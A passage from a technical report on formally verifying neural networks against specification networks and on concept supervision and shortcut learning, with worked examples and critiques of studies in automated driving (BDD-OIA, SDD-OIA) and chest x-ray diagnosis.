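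As a toy example, suppose an image is a single number x between 0 and 1, the redness of one patch. The driving network f has one neuron, h = max(0, x − 0.4), and brakes if h > 0.1. The specification network g has one neuron, k = max(0, x − 0.3), and detects a sign if k > 0.3. The solver searches for an x with k > 0.3 and h ≤ 0.1. The first condition requires x > 0.6 and the second requires x ≤ 0.5, so no such x exists and the property holds. If g instead detected a sign whenever k > 0.1, the solver could return x = 0.45 as a counterexample, because g would detect a sign there and f wouldn't brake.

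Real networks are harder because each ReLU neuron can be on or off, and the solver may have to consider the combinations of these states. Two networks with 30 hidden neurons each have a combined total of 2⁶⁰, or about 10¹⁸, combinations. Good solvers rule out most of these without checking each one, but the worst case is still intractable.

### The experiments with signs and digits

Xie and colleagues built their verifier by slightly modifying an existing solver, Marabou. They tested it on handwritten digits and on ten types of German traffic sign, using three properties. The table gives the number of hidden neurons in f and then in g.

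| Property | Digits: neurons | Digits: outcome | Signs: neurons | Signs: outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| If g detects a given class, f outputs that class | 30, 30 | Counterexamples, one timeout | 36, 15 | Proved every time |
| If the image is realistic, f is confident | 10, 10 | Counterexamples | 10, 10 | Counterexamples |
| f and g give nearly the same outputs | 60, 60 | Counterexamples | 105, 105 | Counterexamples |

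The networks were tiny, and the researchers shrank the sign images to 16 by 16 pixels to keep the task manageable. They ran 2,200 verification tasks on a 1.8 GHz laptop processor with a limit of 30 minutes each, and all but one finished in time. The paper reports run times only as a cumulative graph.

Only 50 of the 2,200 tasks ended in a proof. The many counterexamples are unsurprising, since the researchers had not trained the networks to satisfy the properties. It is more surprising that any proofs succeeded, because they cover every possible input, including random noise, on which two separately trained networks would not normally agree. Xie and colleagues think the low resolution of the signs explains these proofs.

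Another possibility is that some of the specification networks almost never detected anything. If g never outputs "stop sign", the property holds vacuously for every f, even one that never brakes. The paper doesn't report how accurate the specification networks were, so readers can't rule this out. A checker could easily do so by running g on some real signs.

### What the proof leaves out

The proof only covers the signs that g detects:

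| Stop sign in the image | g detects one | What the proof guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | f brakes |
| Yes | No | Nothing |
| No | Yes | f brakes, although it doesn't need to |
| No | No | Nothing |

Any sign that f fails to brake for must therefore be one that g missed, which gives the bound

P(f doesn't brake | stop sign) ≤ P(g detects nothing | stop sign).

The right-hand side is g's *miss rate*. Nobody can prove its value without the pixel definition that g was meant to replace, so people have to estimate it from annotated images.

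Suppose g detects all of 300 independent annotated signs. If its miss rate is p, the chance of detecting them all is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. Setting that equal to 0.05 gives p = 0.0099, so the miss rate is below about 1% with 95% confidence. With zero misses, the bound is roughly 3 divided by the number of signs. A bound of 0.1% therefore requires about 3,000 signs, and a bound of one in a million requires about 3 million.

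A bound of 1% is weak for driving. A car that passes ten stop signs a day passes 3,650 a year, so it could drive through 36 of them and still meet the bound. The 300 images must also show different signs, because 300 frames from one approach to one junction amount to little more than a single test. And the bound applies only to the conditions the images came from. If they all show dry roads in daylight, the test puts no limit on g's miss rate in snow.

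A false alarm in g makes the property harder to prove, because f must then brake for something that isn't a sign, while a miss makes it easier, because f no longer has to brake for that sign. Developers whose proof fails could therefore make it succeed by using a g that misses more signs. To prevent this, someone should choose g and measure its miss rate before anyone tries to verify f.

The team could get the same 1% more simply, without a proof, by running f itself on the 300 signs and checking that it always brakes. The proof becomes useful when engineers retrain f. If they keep using the same 300 images to choose between versions, the results become too favorable, so they need new images. With a proof, g's miss rate carries over to every new version of f that passes verification. The proof also covers images that nobody collected, as long as g detects the sign in them.

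### When both networks share a shortcut

Xie and colleagues advise training g on different data from f, preferably with a different architecture and settings. Otherwise both networks may miss the same signs, as with the people in dark clothing in the earlier example, and the proof can still succeed. If g learned from other images and detects a sign that f doesn't brake for, verification fails and the solver returns a counterexample.

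In the extreme case, a team uses the car's own concept extractor as g. The property "if the extractor outputs 'pedestrian', the car stops" follows from the traffic rule, whatever the extractor has learned. Even the faulty extractor that never outputs "pedestrian" would pass. It would also pass in the ambulance, which would drive towards a pedestrian despite a valid proof that it stops for pedestrians. Marconato and colleagues list neuro-symbolic verification as one of the uses that wrongly learned concepts undermine.

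Using different images protects mainly against input shortcuts, such as relying on a clean white border around the sign. It may not prevent a reasoning shortcut, because two teams that use separate images but only the labels "stop" and "go" can both learn the same confusion. So g needs its own concept annotations, unless someone has certified that the task has no shortcuts.

### Limiting the proof to realistic images

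A property that covers every possible input also covers random noise, which a car's camera will never record. Xie and colleagues exclude most of the noise with an *autoencoder*, a network that compresses an image and then rebuilds it. An autoencoder usually does this badly for images unlike its training data. If a(x) is the rebuilt version of x, the restricted property is

if x and a(x) differ by at most ε, then the original property holds for x.

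This made the counterexamples for the digits more useful. Without the autoencoder, they looked like noise, and the researchers couldn't find any that resembled a digit. The two examples they show from the restricted version do resemble digits, so an engineer could learn something from them.

For a proof, however, the autoencoder adds another way to miss a sign. If it poorly reconstructs a real but unusual scene, such as a stop sign lying on the road after an accident, the proof no longer covers that scene. The miss rate must therefore include every sign that g misses or the autoencoder excludes, and the 300 test signs must pass both networks.

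Nobody has yet exactly defined the concept of a realistic image. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) describes this concept as crucial to most attempts to specify what a correct network is.

### Proving that a property usually holds

Ordinary verification fails if there is even one counterexample, however unlikely. Morettin, Passerini and Sebastiani (2024), in *Probabilistic ML Verification via Weighted Model Integration*, ask instead whether a property holds with at least a chosen probability k. For the stop sign, the condition would be

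P(f brakes | g detects a sign) ≥ k.

To calculate this probability, the designers have to state how likely each input is. In the toy example, suppose every redness from 0 to 1 is equally likely, g detects a sign above 0.45 and f brakes above 0.5. The ordinary property is false, since g detects a sign at 0.48 but f doesn't brake. But f brakes in 0.5/0.55 = 91% of the cases where g detects a sign, so the property holds for k = 0.9. This calculation is exact only for the distribution the designers assumed. If most real signs are faded and have a redness between 0.45 and 0.5, the true figure is far lower.

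The method, *weighted model integration*, divides the inputs into regions where the networks behave linearly and adds up the probability of the regions where the property holds. The computation required grows quickly. Morettin and colleagues tested a network with 96 hidden neurons but only three inputs, checking whether small changes around each of 100 points would alter its answer. With the largest changes, the answer stayed the same for 72 points, changed with a probability below 10% for 16, and changed with a probability above 10% for 12. Ordinary verification would have rejected all 28 points where the answer could change, including the 16 where it was unlikely to.

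The basic version took about 100 seconds for each point in the first group, 27 minutes in the second and 84 minutes in the third. Splitting the problem into parts and starting with the most promising ones cut the third group's time to 46 minutes. Even a 16-by-16 image has 256 inputs instead of three, so the method is far from handling camera images. Morettin and colleagues propose the stop-sign version but didn't run it.

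### Vision-language models as the source of concepts

A team could use a vision-language model such as CLIP instead of training a specification network for every concept. *Concept-based Analysis of Neural Networks via Vision-Language Models* (Mangal, Narodytska and colleagues, 2024) introduces a language for this, Con_spec, in which properties compare the strengths of two concepts. For example, if a network classifies an image as a truck, "wheels" should be stronger than "ears".

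CLIP is too large for a solver to handle easily, so the researchers leave its image network out of the proof. They learn a linear map from the internal features of f to those of CLIP and measure each concept's strength on the mapped features. The solver then only has to consider 512 features, the map and f's final layer. For an image classifier with ten classes, the solver checked each property within seconds.

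The faster method has a drawback because it calculates the concepts from f's own features. If f loses the information that distinguishes two things, the map can't restore it, so f and its specification can make the same mistake. In one example from the paper, the classifier mistook a photograph of a plane for a ship. CLIP identified the plane correctly when it processed the photograph directly, but also classified it as a ship when it received the classifier's features through the map.

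The proofs also depend on whether CLIP's concepts match human ones. Mangal and colleagues checked this on test photographs by measuring, for example, how often CLIP scores trucks higher for "wheels" than for "ears". This check is useful, but CLIP could pass it by giving every truck a high score for "wheels", even when the wheels are hidden.

The properties held only in small regions of the feature space. The researchers divided the trucks and cars into 21 such regions, and every property held in three of them. But each of those three contained only a single point, so the proofs covered no more than a test on one image would.

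### Verifying larger networks

The main obstacle in 2022 was network size. *A Scalable Approach to Probabilistic Neuro-Symbolic Verification* (Manginas, Manginas and colleagues, 2025) tested Marabou, which gives exact answers but took 314 seconds per image to check a small digit classifier. The method the paper proposes is approximate. It starts with the range of values each pixel can take, calculates a range for each neuron in turn, and continues through the logical rule to the final answer.

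They applied it to dashcam images and the rule that a car must brake if there is a red light or a car in front. One network detects the red light and the car, and another chooses between braking and accelerating. The probability that the rule holds is

p = brake + accelerate × (1 − red light) × (1 − car in front).

Suppose that, for every allowed change to an image, "brake" stays between 0.7 and 0.9, "accelerate" between 0.1 and 0.3, "red light" between 0.7 and 0.9, and "car in front" between 0.1 and 0.2. The method's lower bound on p is then 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.708. This is above the cut-off of 0.5, so the property holds. The bound is slightly below the true minimum of 0.724, because the method combines the lowest value of "brake" with the lowest value of "accelerate", although the two always add up to 1. A bound that is too low is safe, since the method may fail to prove a true property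 but can't prove a false one.

Each color image had 240 by 320 pixels, giving it 900 times as many inputs as the small traffic sign images. Each network had six layers, and verification took only 0.09 seconds per image.

| Largest change to any pixel | Images verified |
|---|---|
| 0.00001 | 96.8% |
| 0.00005 | 92.7% |
| 0.0001 | 82.6% |
| 0.0005 | 6.2% |
| 0.001 | 0% |

These changes are extremely small. If brightness runs from 0 to 1, as is usual, one step in an 8-bit image is 1/255, or about 0.004, which is four times the largest change in the table. The approximation may be too loose, so the 0% doesn't show that the networks are fragile. Manginas and colleagues expect tighter approximations and special training to help.

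The property also has the weakness described above. If the detector misses a red light and the other network accelerates, the rule counts as satisfied, so the method can verify an image in which the car drives through a red light.

Other tools have also improved. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) report in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* that seven tools competed on 25 sets of problems. The winner, α,β-CROWN, also calculates ranges, but when they are too loose, it splits the problem into smaller parts and tries again.

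Properties that involve two networks can still be awkward to write. According to *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge*, the standard VNN-LIB format could refer to only one network at a time. Version 2.0 came out in December 2025, according to its announcement on the vnn-list mailing list. Manginas and colleagues avoid the problem by combining their two networks and the rule into one large network, and a team could do the same with f and g.

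Larger models may need a different approach. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin, Neider and colleagues, 2026) advises against trying to prove a whole foundation model correct. It proposes verifying the parts that have precise requirements, such as the rules and the conversion of camera images into concepts. It warns that a mistake in this conversion can have a valid format and still invalidate all the reasoning that follows. It also recommends that a perception system be able to output "unknown", so that the rest of the car doesn't treat a guess as a fact.

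Their proposal includes a monitor that can overrule the main controller while the car is running. In the stop sign example, the car would run g and brake whenever g detects a sign, whatever f outputs. The property then holds without any proof about f. The car would still drive through signs that both networks miss, so g's miss rate matters just as much.

### Which guarantees are proofs

A verification report can combine statements of very different strength. For the methods in this section, they divide as follows:

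| Statement | Proof or estimate | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| f brakes whenever g detects a sign | Proof | A correct solver |
| f gives the same answer for every image within ε of this one | Proof | A correct solver |
| g misses at most 1% of signs | Estimate | Independent, correctly annotated signs from the conditions of use |
| f fails to brake for at most 1% of signs | Estimate | The proof about f and the estimate for g |
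| f brakes at least 90% of the time when g detects a sign | Proof for an assumed distribution | Whether real images follow that distribution |
| "Wheels" is stronger than "ears" in images classified as trucks | Proof for a region of f's features | CLIP's concepts and the learned map |

Even the first two depend on software that can contain mistakes. The contest therefore awards 10 points for a correct result and deducts 150 for a wrong one. Anyone can check a counterexample by running the network on it, but a false proof is harder to detect. So when tools disagreed, the organizers accepted a claimed violation only if the tool produced a working counterexample.

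Some methods use an estimate in a proof. *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction* (2025) treats a perception network's output, such as a car's position in its lane, as the true value plus an error. *Conformal prediction* uses errors on held-out examples to find a bound that new errors should stay within, with a chosen probability. The proof then only has to show that the car is safe for every error within the bound. The final guarantee is still probabilistic because a new error can fall outside the bound.

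The estimate must also be cautious enough. *Conservative Perception Models for Probabilistic Verification* (2025) warns that a model of perception errors fitted to ordinary data may understate those errors, so that an unsafe system passes verification. The threshold at which a monitor takes control must be cautious enough too. Testing can help engineers choose it, but Zheng and colleagues stress that a threshold chosen this way does not provide a formal guarantee.

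Knowing which tool was used may not be enough to tell whether a result is a proof or a probabilistic guarantee. NNV, one of the contest's entrants, normally produces proofs, but Kaulen and colleagues note that it also has a method for larger networks that gives only probabilistic guarantees.

### Who could supply specification networks

The simplest source of the specification network g is the team that built f, but that team also benefits if g misses difficult signs. Xie and colleagues suggest that researchers and companies could share specification networks in public collections, as they already share datasets, and published their own as a start. They also suggest that regulators or certification bodies such as Germany's TÜV could provide reference networks.

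An official network would make it harder for manufacturers to pass verification by choosing a weak g, and they could all rely on one careful measurement of its miss rate. The network would need separate miss rates for night, rain and snow, and different versions for different countries, since a Japanese stop sign is a triangle. But if the network were public, manufacturers could train their cars to imitate it. Their proofs would succeed more easily, and cars from every company might miss the same signs. A certification body could reduce this risk by keeping a second network secret and running the verification itself.

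The supplier would also have to balance g's accuracy against its size. A larger g would probably miss fewer signs, but the solver has to analyze g as well as f, so a network accurate enough to trust may be too large to use in a proof.

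## Evidence from automated driving

Much of the published evidence on concept supervision in driving comes from one dashcam dataset, BDD-OIA. There, training with concept annotations made a model much better at recognizing concepts but slightly worse at choosing actions. Its concept predictions were still far from reliable even when every concept was annotated on every training image.

### The images and the rules

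*Explainable Object-induced Action Decision for Autonomous Vehicles* (Xu, Yang and colleagues, 2020) introduced BDD-OIA, a dataset built from 22,924 five-second clips of busy scenes with at least five pedestrians or cyclists and more than five vehicles. Crowd workers marked which of four actions were possible in each clip and which of 21 concepts explained why. Several actions can be possible at once, so the labels describe what a driver could do rather than what the real driver did.

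For their 2023 experiments, Marconato and colleagues linked the concepts to the actions with these rules:

| Action | Concepts that call for it | Concepts that block it |
|---|---|---|
| Move forward | Green light, traffic to follow, clear road | Any reason to stop |
| Stop | Red light, traffic sign, or a car, person, rider or other obstacle in the way | None |
| Turn left | Left-turn lane, green light for the turn, car in front turning left | No lane on the left, an obstacle in it, a solid line |
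| Turn right | The same for the right | The same for the right |

The "person" concept is hard to extract because the average image contains eight pedestrians, many of whom give the car no reason to stop. The extractor has to determine whether someone is in the way, usually from the last frame of the clip, which doesn't show which way the person is walking.

Some concepts are also rare. The published counts list 5,255 riders as obstacles but only 163 people and 233 cars, which is implausible for city traffic, so the rows may be out of order. Either way, three of the four kinds of obstacle have fewer than 500 examples each. If these are spread evenly across the dataset, the test set has fewer than 100 of each, too few to show that a model rarely misses them.

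The annotations also have gaps and mistakes. *Improving Explainable Object-induced Model through Uncertainty for Automated Vehicles* (2024) removed duplicates and images with missing or empty annotations, which left 7,946 training images out of about 16,000. *VLMs Guided Interpretable Decision Making for Autonomous Driving* (2025) shows an image annotated "traffic light is green" in which no traffic light is visible.

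### What the annotations changed

In 2023, Marconato and colleagues trained DeepProbLog, which applies the rules strictly, with and without concept annotations. An object detector first turned each image into 2,048 numbers, and a five-layer network predicted the 21 concepts from those numbers instead of the raw image. The table gives F1 scores out of 100, averaged over ten runs.

| Model | Labels | Concepts |
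|---|---|---|
| DeepProbLog, labels only | 71.4 | 39.4 |
| With an entropy term | 72.1 | 48.1 |
| With concept annotations | 68.2 | 60.5 |
| With both | 68.3 | 61.7 |
| Concepts trained first, then frozen | 64.8 | 60.3 |
| Concept bottleneck model with extra unnamed concepts | 70.8 | 62.1 |

The annotations raised the concept score by 21 points and lowered the label score by 3. They also reduced the standard deviation of the concept score between runs from 6.2 points to 0.1. We would expect this if each run without annotations converged to a different one of the many wrong solutions. The researchers count about 10⁹⁰³ maps from true to predicted concepts that fit the rules.

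The entropy term gave the best label score and improved the concept predictions somewhat. But for some actions, the model still predicted the same combination of concepts whatever was in the image.

Freezing the concepts was unnecessary here, since training on labels and concepts together gave the same concept score and a label score 3.4 points higher. The frozen version's concept score was only 60.3, even though its extractor never saw a label, so ambiguity in the rules cannot have caused its errors. Most of the remaining errors must therefore come from something else, such as bad annotations, rare concepts or details that the object detector had already discarded. A newer vision model might preserve more of those details.

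The bottleneck model in the last row has the best concept score and nearly the best label score, so it seems to avoid the trade-off. However, its decision layer also receives concepts that nobody named or annotated. These can carry any information that the 21 named concepts leave out, so checking the named concepts would not cover everything the decision depends on.

### Why left turns failed

Concept supervision brought the predicted concepts closer to the true ones for every action except turning left. Marconato and colleagues attribute this exception to the conflict mentioned earlier between the left-turn labels and annotations that mark the concepts needed for a left turn as absent. Every version of DeepProbLog learned to predict those concepts as absent too.

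The counts published by Xu and colleagues fit this diagnosis. Annotators judged a move to the left possible in at least 5,064 clips but recorded the three concepts that permit one only 1,404 times in total. At least 72% of those clips therefore have no recorded reason that would satisfy the rule. The corresponding concepts for a move to the right appear 12,264 times, which is more than the number of clips where annotators judged that move possible.

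The rule may be as much at fault as the annotators. Xu and colleagues wanted separate classes for lane changes, but merged them with turns because the footage offered few chances to turn. A car can move into a free lane on its left without being in a turning lane, having a green light for a turn or following a turning car. An annotator would correctly mark all three concepts as absent, and the rule would still forbid the move.

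This also changes how we should interpret the 3-point fall in the label score. A model trained only on labels can activate "left-turn lane" whenever that is required to permit a left turn. Once annotations contradict this, the rule blocks the turn and the predicted label is wrong. The label score averages four actions, so a fall of about 13 points on left turns alone would account for the whole difference. The result is therefore weak evidence that better concepts lead to worse decisions.

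The conflict affects some rules more than others. *Soft Ontology Priors over Latent Concept Posteriors for Weakly Supervised Neuro-Symbolic Learning* (2026) reduces BDD-OIA to six concepts and a choice between stopping and going. It reports that the rule, when checked against the data before training, agreed with 97.1% of the stop labels. The same check on left turns would have exposed the problem in 2023, before any model was trained.

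### Why the survey counts this as a failure

The 2026 survey by Marconato and colleagues assesses whether each remedy prevents all reasoning shortcuts on each kind of task. It finds that concept supervision does so for digits, Kandinsky patterns and simple 3D scenes, but not for BDD-OIA.

The survey's general discussion suggests one reason, that BDD-OIA's annotations can't cover every combination of concepts. The other is probably the 2023 experiment, in which the supervised model still failed on left turns and its concept score stayed near 60. In their digit experiments, the same researchers treated scores below about 95 as a likely sign of a shortcut.

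The cross fairly indicates that concept supervision has not solved this task, but it could mislead readers into thinking the remaining errors are all reasoning shortcuts. A reasoning shortcut fits the training labels as well as possible, but the supervised model appears to fit them less well than the unsupervised one. The frozen extractor, which had no labels to fit, made about as many mistakes. The experiment shows that these annotations and image features were not good enough, but it doesn't show what better ones would achieve.

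### Calibrating the concepts

In 2024, Marconato and colleagues used the same images to test bears, their ensemble of extractors that disagree about ambiguous concepts. They measured calibration error, the gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy.

| Method | All concepts jointly | Forward and stop | Right | Left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepProbLog | 84% | 75% | 79% | 59% |
| Ordinary ensemble | 79% | 62% | 71% | 37% |
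| Probabilistic concept bottleneck | 68% | 26% | 26% | 11% |
| bears | 58% | 14% | 10% | 2% |

DeepProbLog alone was almost certain of its concept predictions, though most were wrong and its concept F1 score was 34 out of 100. An ordinary ensemble barely helped, because its training does not encourage its members to learn different interpretations that all satisfy the rules. With bears, the error for each group of concepts fell to 14% or less, but the joint error was still high at 58%.

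This helps a person decide which concepts to distrust and what to annotate next, but it does not correct the concepts. According to the survey, this kind of awareness does not reduce reasoning shortcuts. If bears splits its probability between "pedestrian" and "red light", the ambulance still can't identify which one is ahead. It would need a safe response to that uncertainty, such as slowing down, but a car that slowed for every doubtful concept might make very little progress.

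Good calibration is also easy to achieve on rare concepts. Annotators recorded a left-turn lane in 154 of the 22,924 clips, or 0.7%. A model that gave every image a 0.7% chance of showing one would be perfectly calibrated but couldn't tell which images did. The 2% error on left turns therefore doesn't show that the model can recognize the concepts involved.

### The synthetic ambulance test

BDD-OIA's images are fixed, so researchers can't use them to create situations the camera never recorded. Bortolotti and colleagues built a synthetic version, SDD-OIA, with the same actions, concepts and default rules. Their program picks the actions, then a set of concepts that leads to them, and renders a matching 3D street scene.

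They used it to turn the ambulance example into an experiment. Models trained under the rules for the car had to choose actions under the rules for the ambulance. Only the concept bottleneck model received concept annotations, which covered nine high-stakes concepts, such as people, riders and red lights, on about 700 examples. The scores are average F1, where 1 is perfect.

| Model | Labels | Concepts | Labels, ambulance |
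|---|---|---|---|
| Concept bottleneck model | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.45 |
| DeepProbLog | 0.80 | 0.49 | 0.62 |
| Logic tensor networks | 0.82 | 0.46 | 0.72 |
| Ordinary neural network | 0.93 | 0.44 | 0.47 |
| Classifier built on CLIP | 0.90 | 0.43 | 0.81 |

The model with annotations predicted concepts best and labels worst, both in the car and in the ambulance. Bortolotti and colleagues say its labels were poor because its linear decision layer, which adds up weighted concepts, is too simple to learn the rules.

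That explanation works for their Kandinsky task, where the same kind of model scored 0.36 on the labels, because a weighted sum can't express whether two objects have the same color. But it doesn't work well for the driving rules. For a left turn, we can give each of the three permitting concepts a weight of 1 and each of the three blocking concepts a weight of −3, then allow the turn if the total is above 0.5. One permitting concept is then enough to allow the turn, but any blocking concept prevents it, even when all three permitting concepts are present. The same weights work for turning right and moving forward, and stopping needs only a sum of the reasons to stop, so a linear layer given correct concepts could apply every rule in the table.

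However, the concepts were incorrect, which may explain more. Annotators covered only two of the twelve concepts about turning, the green lights, so the model had to infer the lanes, obstacles and solid lines from the labels. In the roughly comparable BDD-OIA experiment, the frozen extractor had a concept score of 60.3, and its labels reached only 64.8 even though the rules were given. A label score of 0.60 is not surprising for concepts of this quality, whatever the decision layer. Testing DeepProbLog with the same 700 annotations would settle the matter, but the comparison doesn't include that test.

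In the ambulance, it matters more that the layer was learned. A designer can give DeepProbLog the ambulance's rules directly, but can't do this with a learned layer. Unless someone retrains that layer, it keeps applying the car's rules, however good its concepts are.

The classifier built on CLIP had the lowest concept score but the best ambulance score, so a low concept score doesn't necessarily mean that a model will handle the ambulance badly. Its concepts were extracted from its internal features after training, by a method that can add noise, so the concept score may understate what the model had learned. The ambulance score is also an average over four actions, so it doesn't show how often a model would have driven at a pedestrian, which is the failure in the example.

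### Results from 2025 and 2026

Newer work still finds that a few annotations help more than clever use of the rules. *Soft Ontology Priors over Latent Concept Posteriors for Weakly Supervised Neuro-Symbolic Learning* gives a model expert knowledge about traffic and tests it on the six-concept version of BDD-OIA. The model's concept F1 score was at most 0.498 without annotations and far higher with sparse concept annotations. The paper notes that a single decision to stop or go barely constrains six concepts.

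The prototype method's poor driving results showed that a small set of annotations is not always enough. But those results can't be compared directly with the 2023 ones. For DeepProbLog without annotations, Andolfi and Giunchiglia report a concept score of 0.08 out of 1, whereas the 2023 experiment gave 39.4 out of 100 on the same dataset. The papers probably average their scores differently, so comparisons are safe only within one paper.

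*Can VLMs Reason Robustly?* (2026) tests concept supervision on a vision-language model, using 6,820 training images from SDD-OIA. Fine-tuning on the concept annotations raised the model's concept accuracy from 0% to 37.3% on ordinary test images and to 31.9% on images with combinations of actions held out of training. The initial score of 0% on yes-or-no questions suggests that an image counts as correct only if all 21 answers are right. If so, and if mistakes are independent, 37.3% corresponds to about 95% accuracy on each concept. That would be a large improvement, but the model would still make at least one mistake on almost two thirds of the ordinary test images.

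The small drop on held-out combinations is encouraging, because the main worry about partial annotation is that a model will fail on combinations it hasn't seen. But these scenes are rendered, and a pedestrian looks much the same from one image to the next.

*An End-to-End Decision-Aware Multi-Scale Attention-Based Model for Explainable Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes nu-AR, a set of 1,502 real images from the nuScenes driving dataset. Its four actions and 21 reasons are similar to those in BDD-OIA. Training an extractor on one set and testing it on the other would show whether it had learned to recognize red lights in general or only in one collection of footage.

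### Use in deployed cars

None of these studies documents a deployed driving system that uses concept supervision as this report defines it. Companies may use it without describing it in research papers.

Traditional driving systems use something close to concept-level supervision. They first detect objects and then decide what to do, and engineers can train the detector on images in which people have marked the pedestrians and traffic lights. But *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (2026) argues that these systems are giving way commercially to end-to-end models, which learn to drive directly from sensor data. An end-to-end model may have no "pedestrian" output for anyone to annotate or check.

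Shortcut learning persists in these models. *Driving the Wrong Way* (2026) analyzed the concepts that end-to-end driving models had learned and found that correlations with no clear causal basis often affected the models' predictions.

Detectors can still help to train an end-to-end model. In *Perception Modules Meet End-to-End Driving*, Zhang, Parkhimchyk and colleagues (2026) used two networks as teachers, one that outlines objects and one that detects them. The first taught the driving model to ignore irrelevant background, and the second taught it to represent scenes alike if they contained similar objects and called for similar driving. All six models tested improved on the NAVSIM driving benchmark, by 1.4 points in one case and 1.0 in another. The teachers are not used when the car is driving, so the model stays fast, but a checker has no more concepts to inspect than before.

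## Evidence from medical imaging

Researchers have repeatedly shown that chest x-ray networks use hospital marks, medical devices and patients' age or sex as shortcuts. There is much less evidence that concept annotations prevent this. In the best-known medical experiment, a model graded knee arthritis by first identifying named findings, without losing accuracy, but the researchers did not test it for shortcuts.

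### Hospitals and chest drains

In their pneumonia study, Zech and colleagues used 158,323 chest x-rays from three hospital systems. They measured accuracy by the AUC, the probability that a network scores a random patient with the disease above a random patient without it. The table shows the results for a network trained on images from Mount Sinai and the National Institutes of Health (NIH).

| Test images | AUC |
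|---|---|
| Mount Sinai and NIH together | 0.931 |
| Mount Sinai only | 0.805 |
| NIH only | 0.733 |
| Indiana, not used in training | 0.815 |

The score on the combined data is much higher than the score at either hospital because pneumonia was far more common at Mount Sinai. If we pick a patient with pneumonia and one without from the combined data, they come from different hospitals about three quarters of the time. A network can rank most of those pairs correctly by recognizing the hospital. Ranking patients by hospital alone gave an AUC of 0.861. A separate network identified the hospital correctly in all but 14 of 30,450 test images.

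The network therefore detected pneumonia from the lungs about as well in Indiana as at Mount Sinai. Its score fell from 0.931 to 0.815 because the hospital an x-ray came from no longer helped it predict pneumonia. The Indiana figure is imprecise, since only 39 of the x-rays there showed pneumonia.

Medical devices cause a similar problem. Doctors treat a collapsed lung by inserting a chest drain, so a network that looks for drains mostly finds patients whose doctors have already made the diagnosis. A network by Oakden-Rayner and colleagues had an AUC of 0.940 on images with drains and 0.770 on images without, according to *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP* (Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues, 2026). *Detecting Shortcuts in Medical Images* (2022) reports that accuracy fell on two datasets when the researchers left out images with drains.

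Pedersen and colleagues found a much smaller gap in MedCLIP, a medical vision-language model. A simple classifier trained on its features scored 0.840 with drains and 0.812 without. But software produced the drain labels for patients without a collapsed lung, and three of the five images the researchers inspected showed a drain that the labels missed.

Better annotations would help and need not be expensive. Non-experts have already marked chest drains by hand in 3,709 images of collapsed lungs. A checker can use such annotations to test a model separately on patients without drains, even if the model never trains on "drain" as a concept.

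### Age and sex in place of disease

Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2020), in *Deep Learning Applied to Chest X-Rays*, studied 1,296 patients with acute respiratory failure. Networks could identify a patient's sex from the x-ray with an AUC of 0.96 and detect a pacemaker with an AUC of 0.97. The AUC for age was only 0.72 in this group, but reached 0.90 and 0.95 in two larger public datasets.

The researchers then tested whether networks would use these attributes to diagnose disease. They selected training patients so that an attribute matched the diagnosis perfectly. For example, every patient with heart failure might be a woman and every other patient a man. In the test set, the attribute and the diagnosis were unrelated. The table gives the AUC when the attribute was sex.

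| Patients and diagnosis | Balanced training data | Sex matches diagnosis in training |
|---|---|---|
| Respiratory failure patients, heart failure | 0.81 | 0.66 |
| MIMIC-CXR, pneumonia | 0.78 | 0.53 |
| CheXpert, pneumonia | 0.82 | 0.63 |

When heart failure and sex are perfectly correlated in the training data, a network can fit the labels by learning to detect either one. Sex is easier to detect, so the network mostly learns that. Real hospital data rarely contain such an extreme correlation, and the test set for the respiratory failure patients had only 111 people.

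Jabbour and colleagues reduced shortcut learning without annotating any findings. They first trained a network to diagnose pneumonia on data without the skew, then trained only its last layer on the skewed heart failure diagnoses. When the skew was in age, the AUC rose from 0.66 to 0.84. The researchers suggest that features such as fluid in the lungs help to diagnose both conditions. This approach needs unskewed data for a related diagnosis. It doesn't require anyone to name the features it transfers, so a checker gets a more robust model but no concepts to inspect.

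Some use of age may be medically justified. Glaucoma and aging both change the optic disc, for example, so removing signs of age from an image could also remove signs of disease. Sharma (2026), in *Shortcut or Overlap?*, separates this from a shortcut by testing the features that foundation models compute from medical images:

1. Remove the directions in the features that represent age and sex, retrain a simple classifier and measure how much the AUC falls.
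2. Pair each patient who has the disease with a healthy patient of the same sex and nearly the same age.
3. Repeat the removal on these pairs, where age and sex no longer predict the disease.

If removing age or sex information lowers the AUC at first but not in the matched pairs, the original fall came from a shortcut; if the AUC still falls in the matched pairs, the signs of disease overlap with those of age or sex. On chest x-rays, removal lowered the AUC by 0.013 to 0.026 for an enlarged heart and for fluid around the lungs. After matching, any remaining loss was below 0.005, the smallest difference the test could reliably detect. These shortcuts were real but contributed little to accuracy. In a small glaucoma dataset whose healthy patients were younger, removal lowered the AUC by up to 0.09 before matching.

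Sharma also trained one of the eye models further on the glaucoma data. Its AUC stayed the same, but its glaucoma scores for healthy eyes tracked age almost twice as strongly as before. Someone who checked only the AUC would not have noticed that healthy older patients had become more likely to get a false alarm.

### Findings that stand in for each other

Chest x-ray networks often predict many findings at once, such as an enlarged heart, a lung mass or fluid in the lungs. A concept bottleneck model could use these findings as its concepts, so it matters whether a network detects each one separately.

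*RoentMod* (Cooke, Jung and colleagues, 2026) tested whether networks use shortcuts, using an image generator that adds a chosen finding to a real x-ray. In every network tested, adding one finding changed the predictions for the others. Ark+, a chest x-ray foundation model, used such shortcuts least, but adding a lung mass still raised all its predictions by 20 to 58 percentile points.

Part of this change in predictions may be legitimate, because the generator sometimes adds more than the researchers requested. Two radiology readers judged 93% of 800 edited images realistic, but for most other findings, an enlarged heart also appeared in 35% to 50% of the images. A network that reports an enlarged heart in those images is correct. The enlarged hearts can't explain why adding fluid in the lungs changed the predictions for a hernia.

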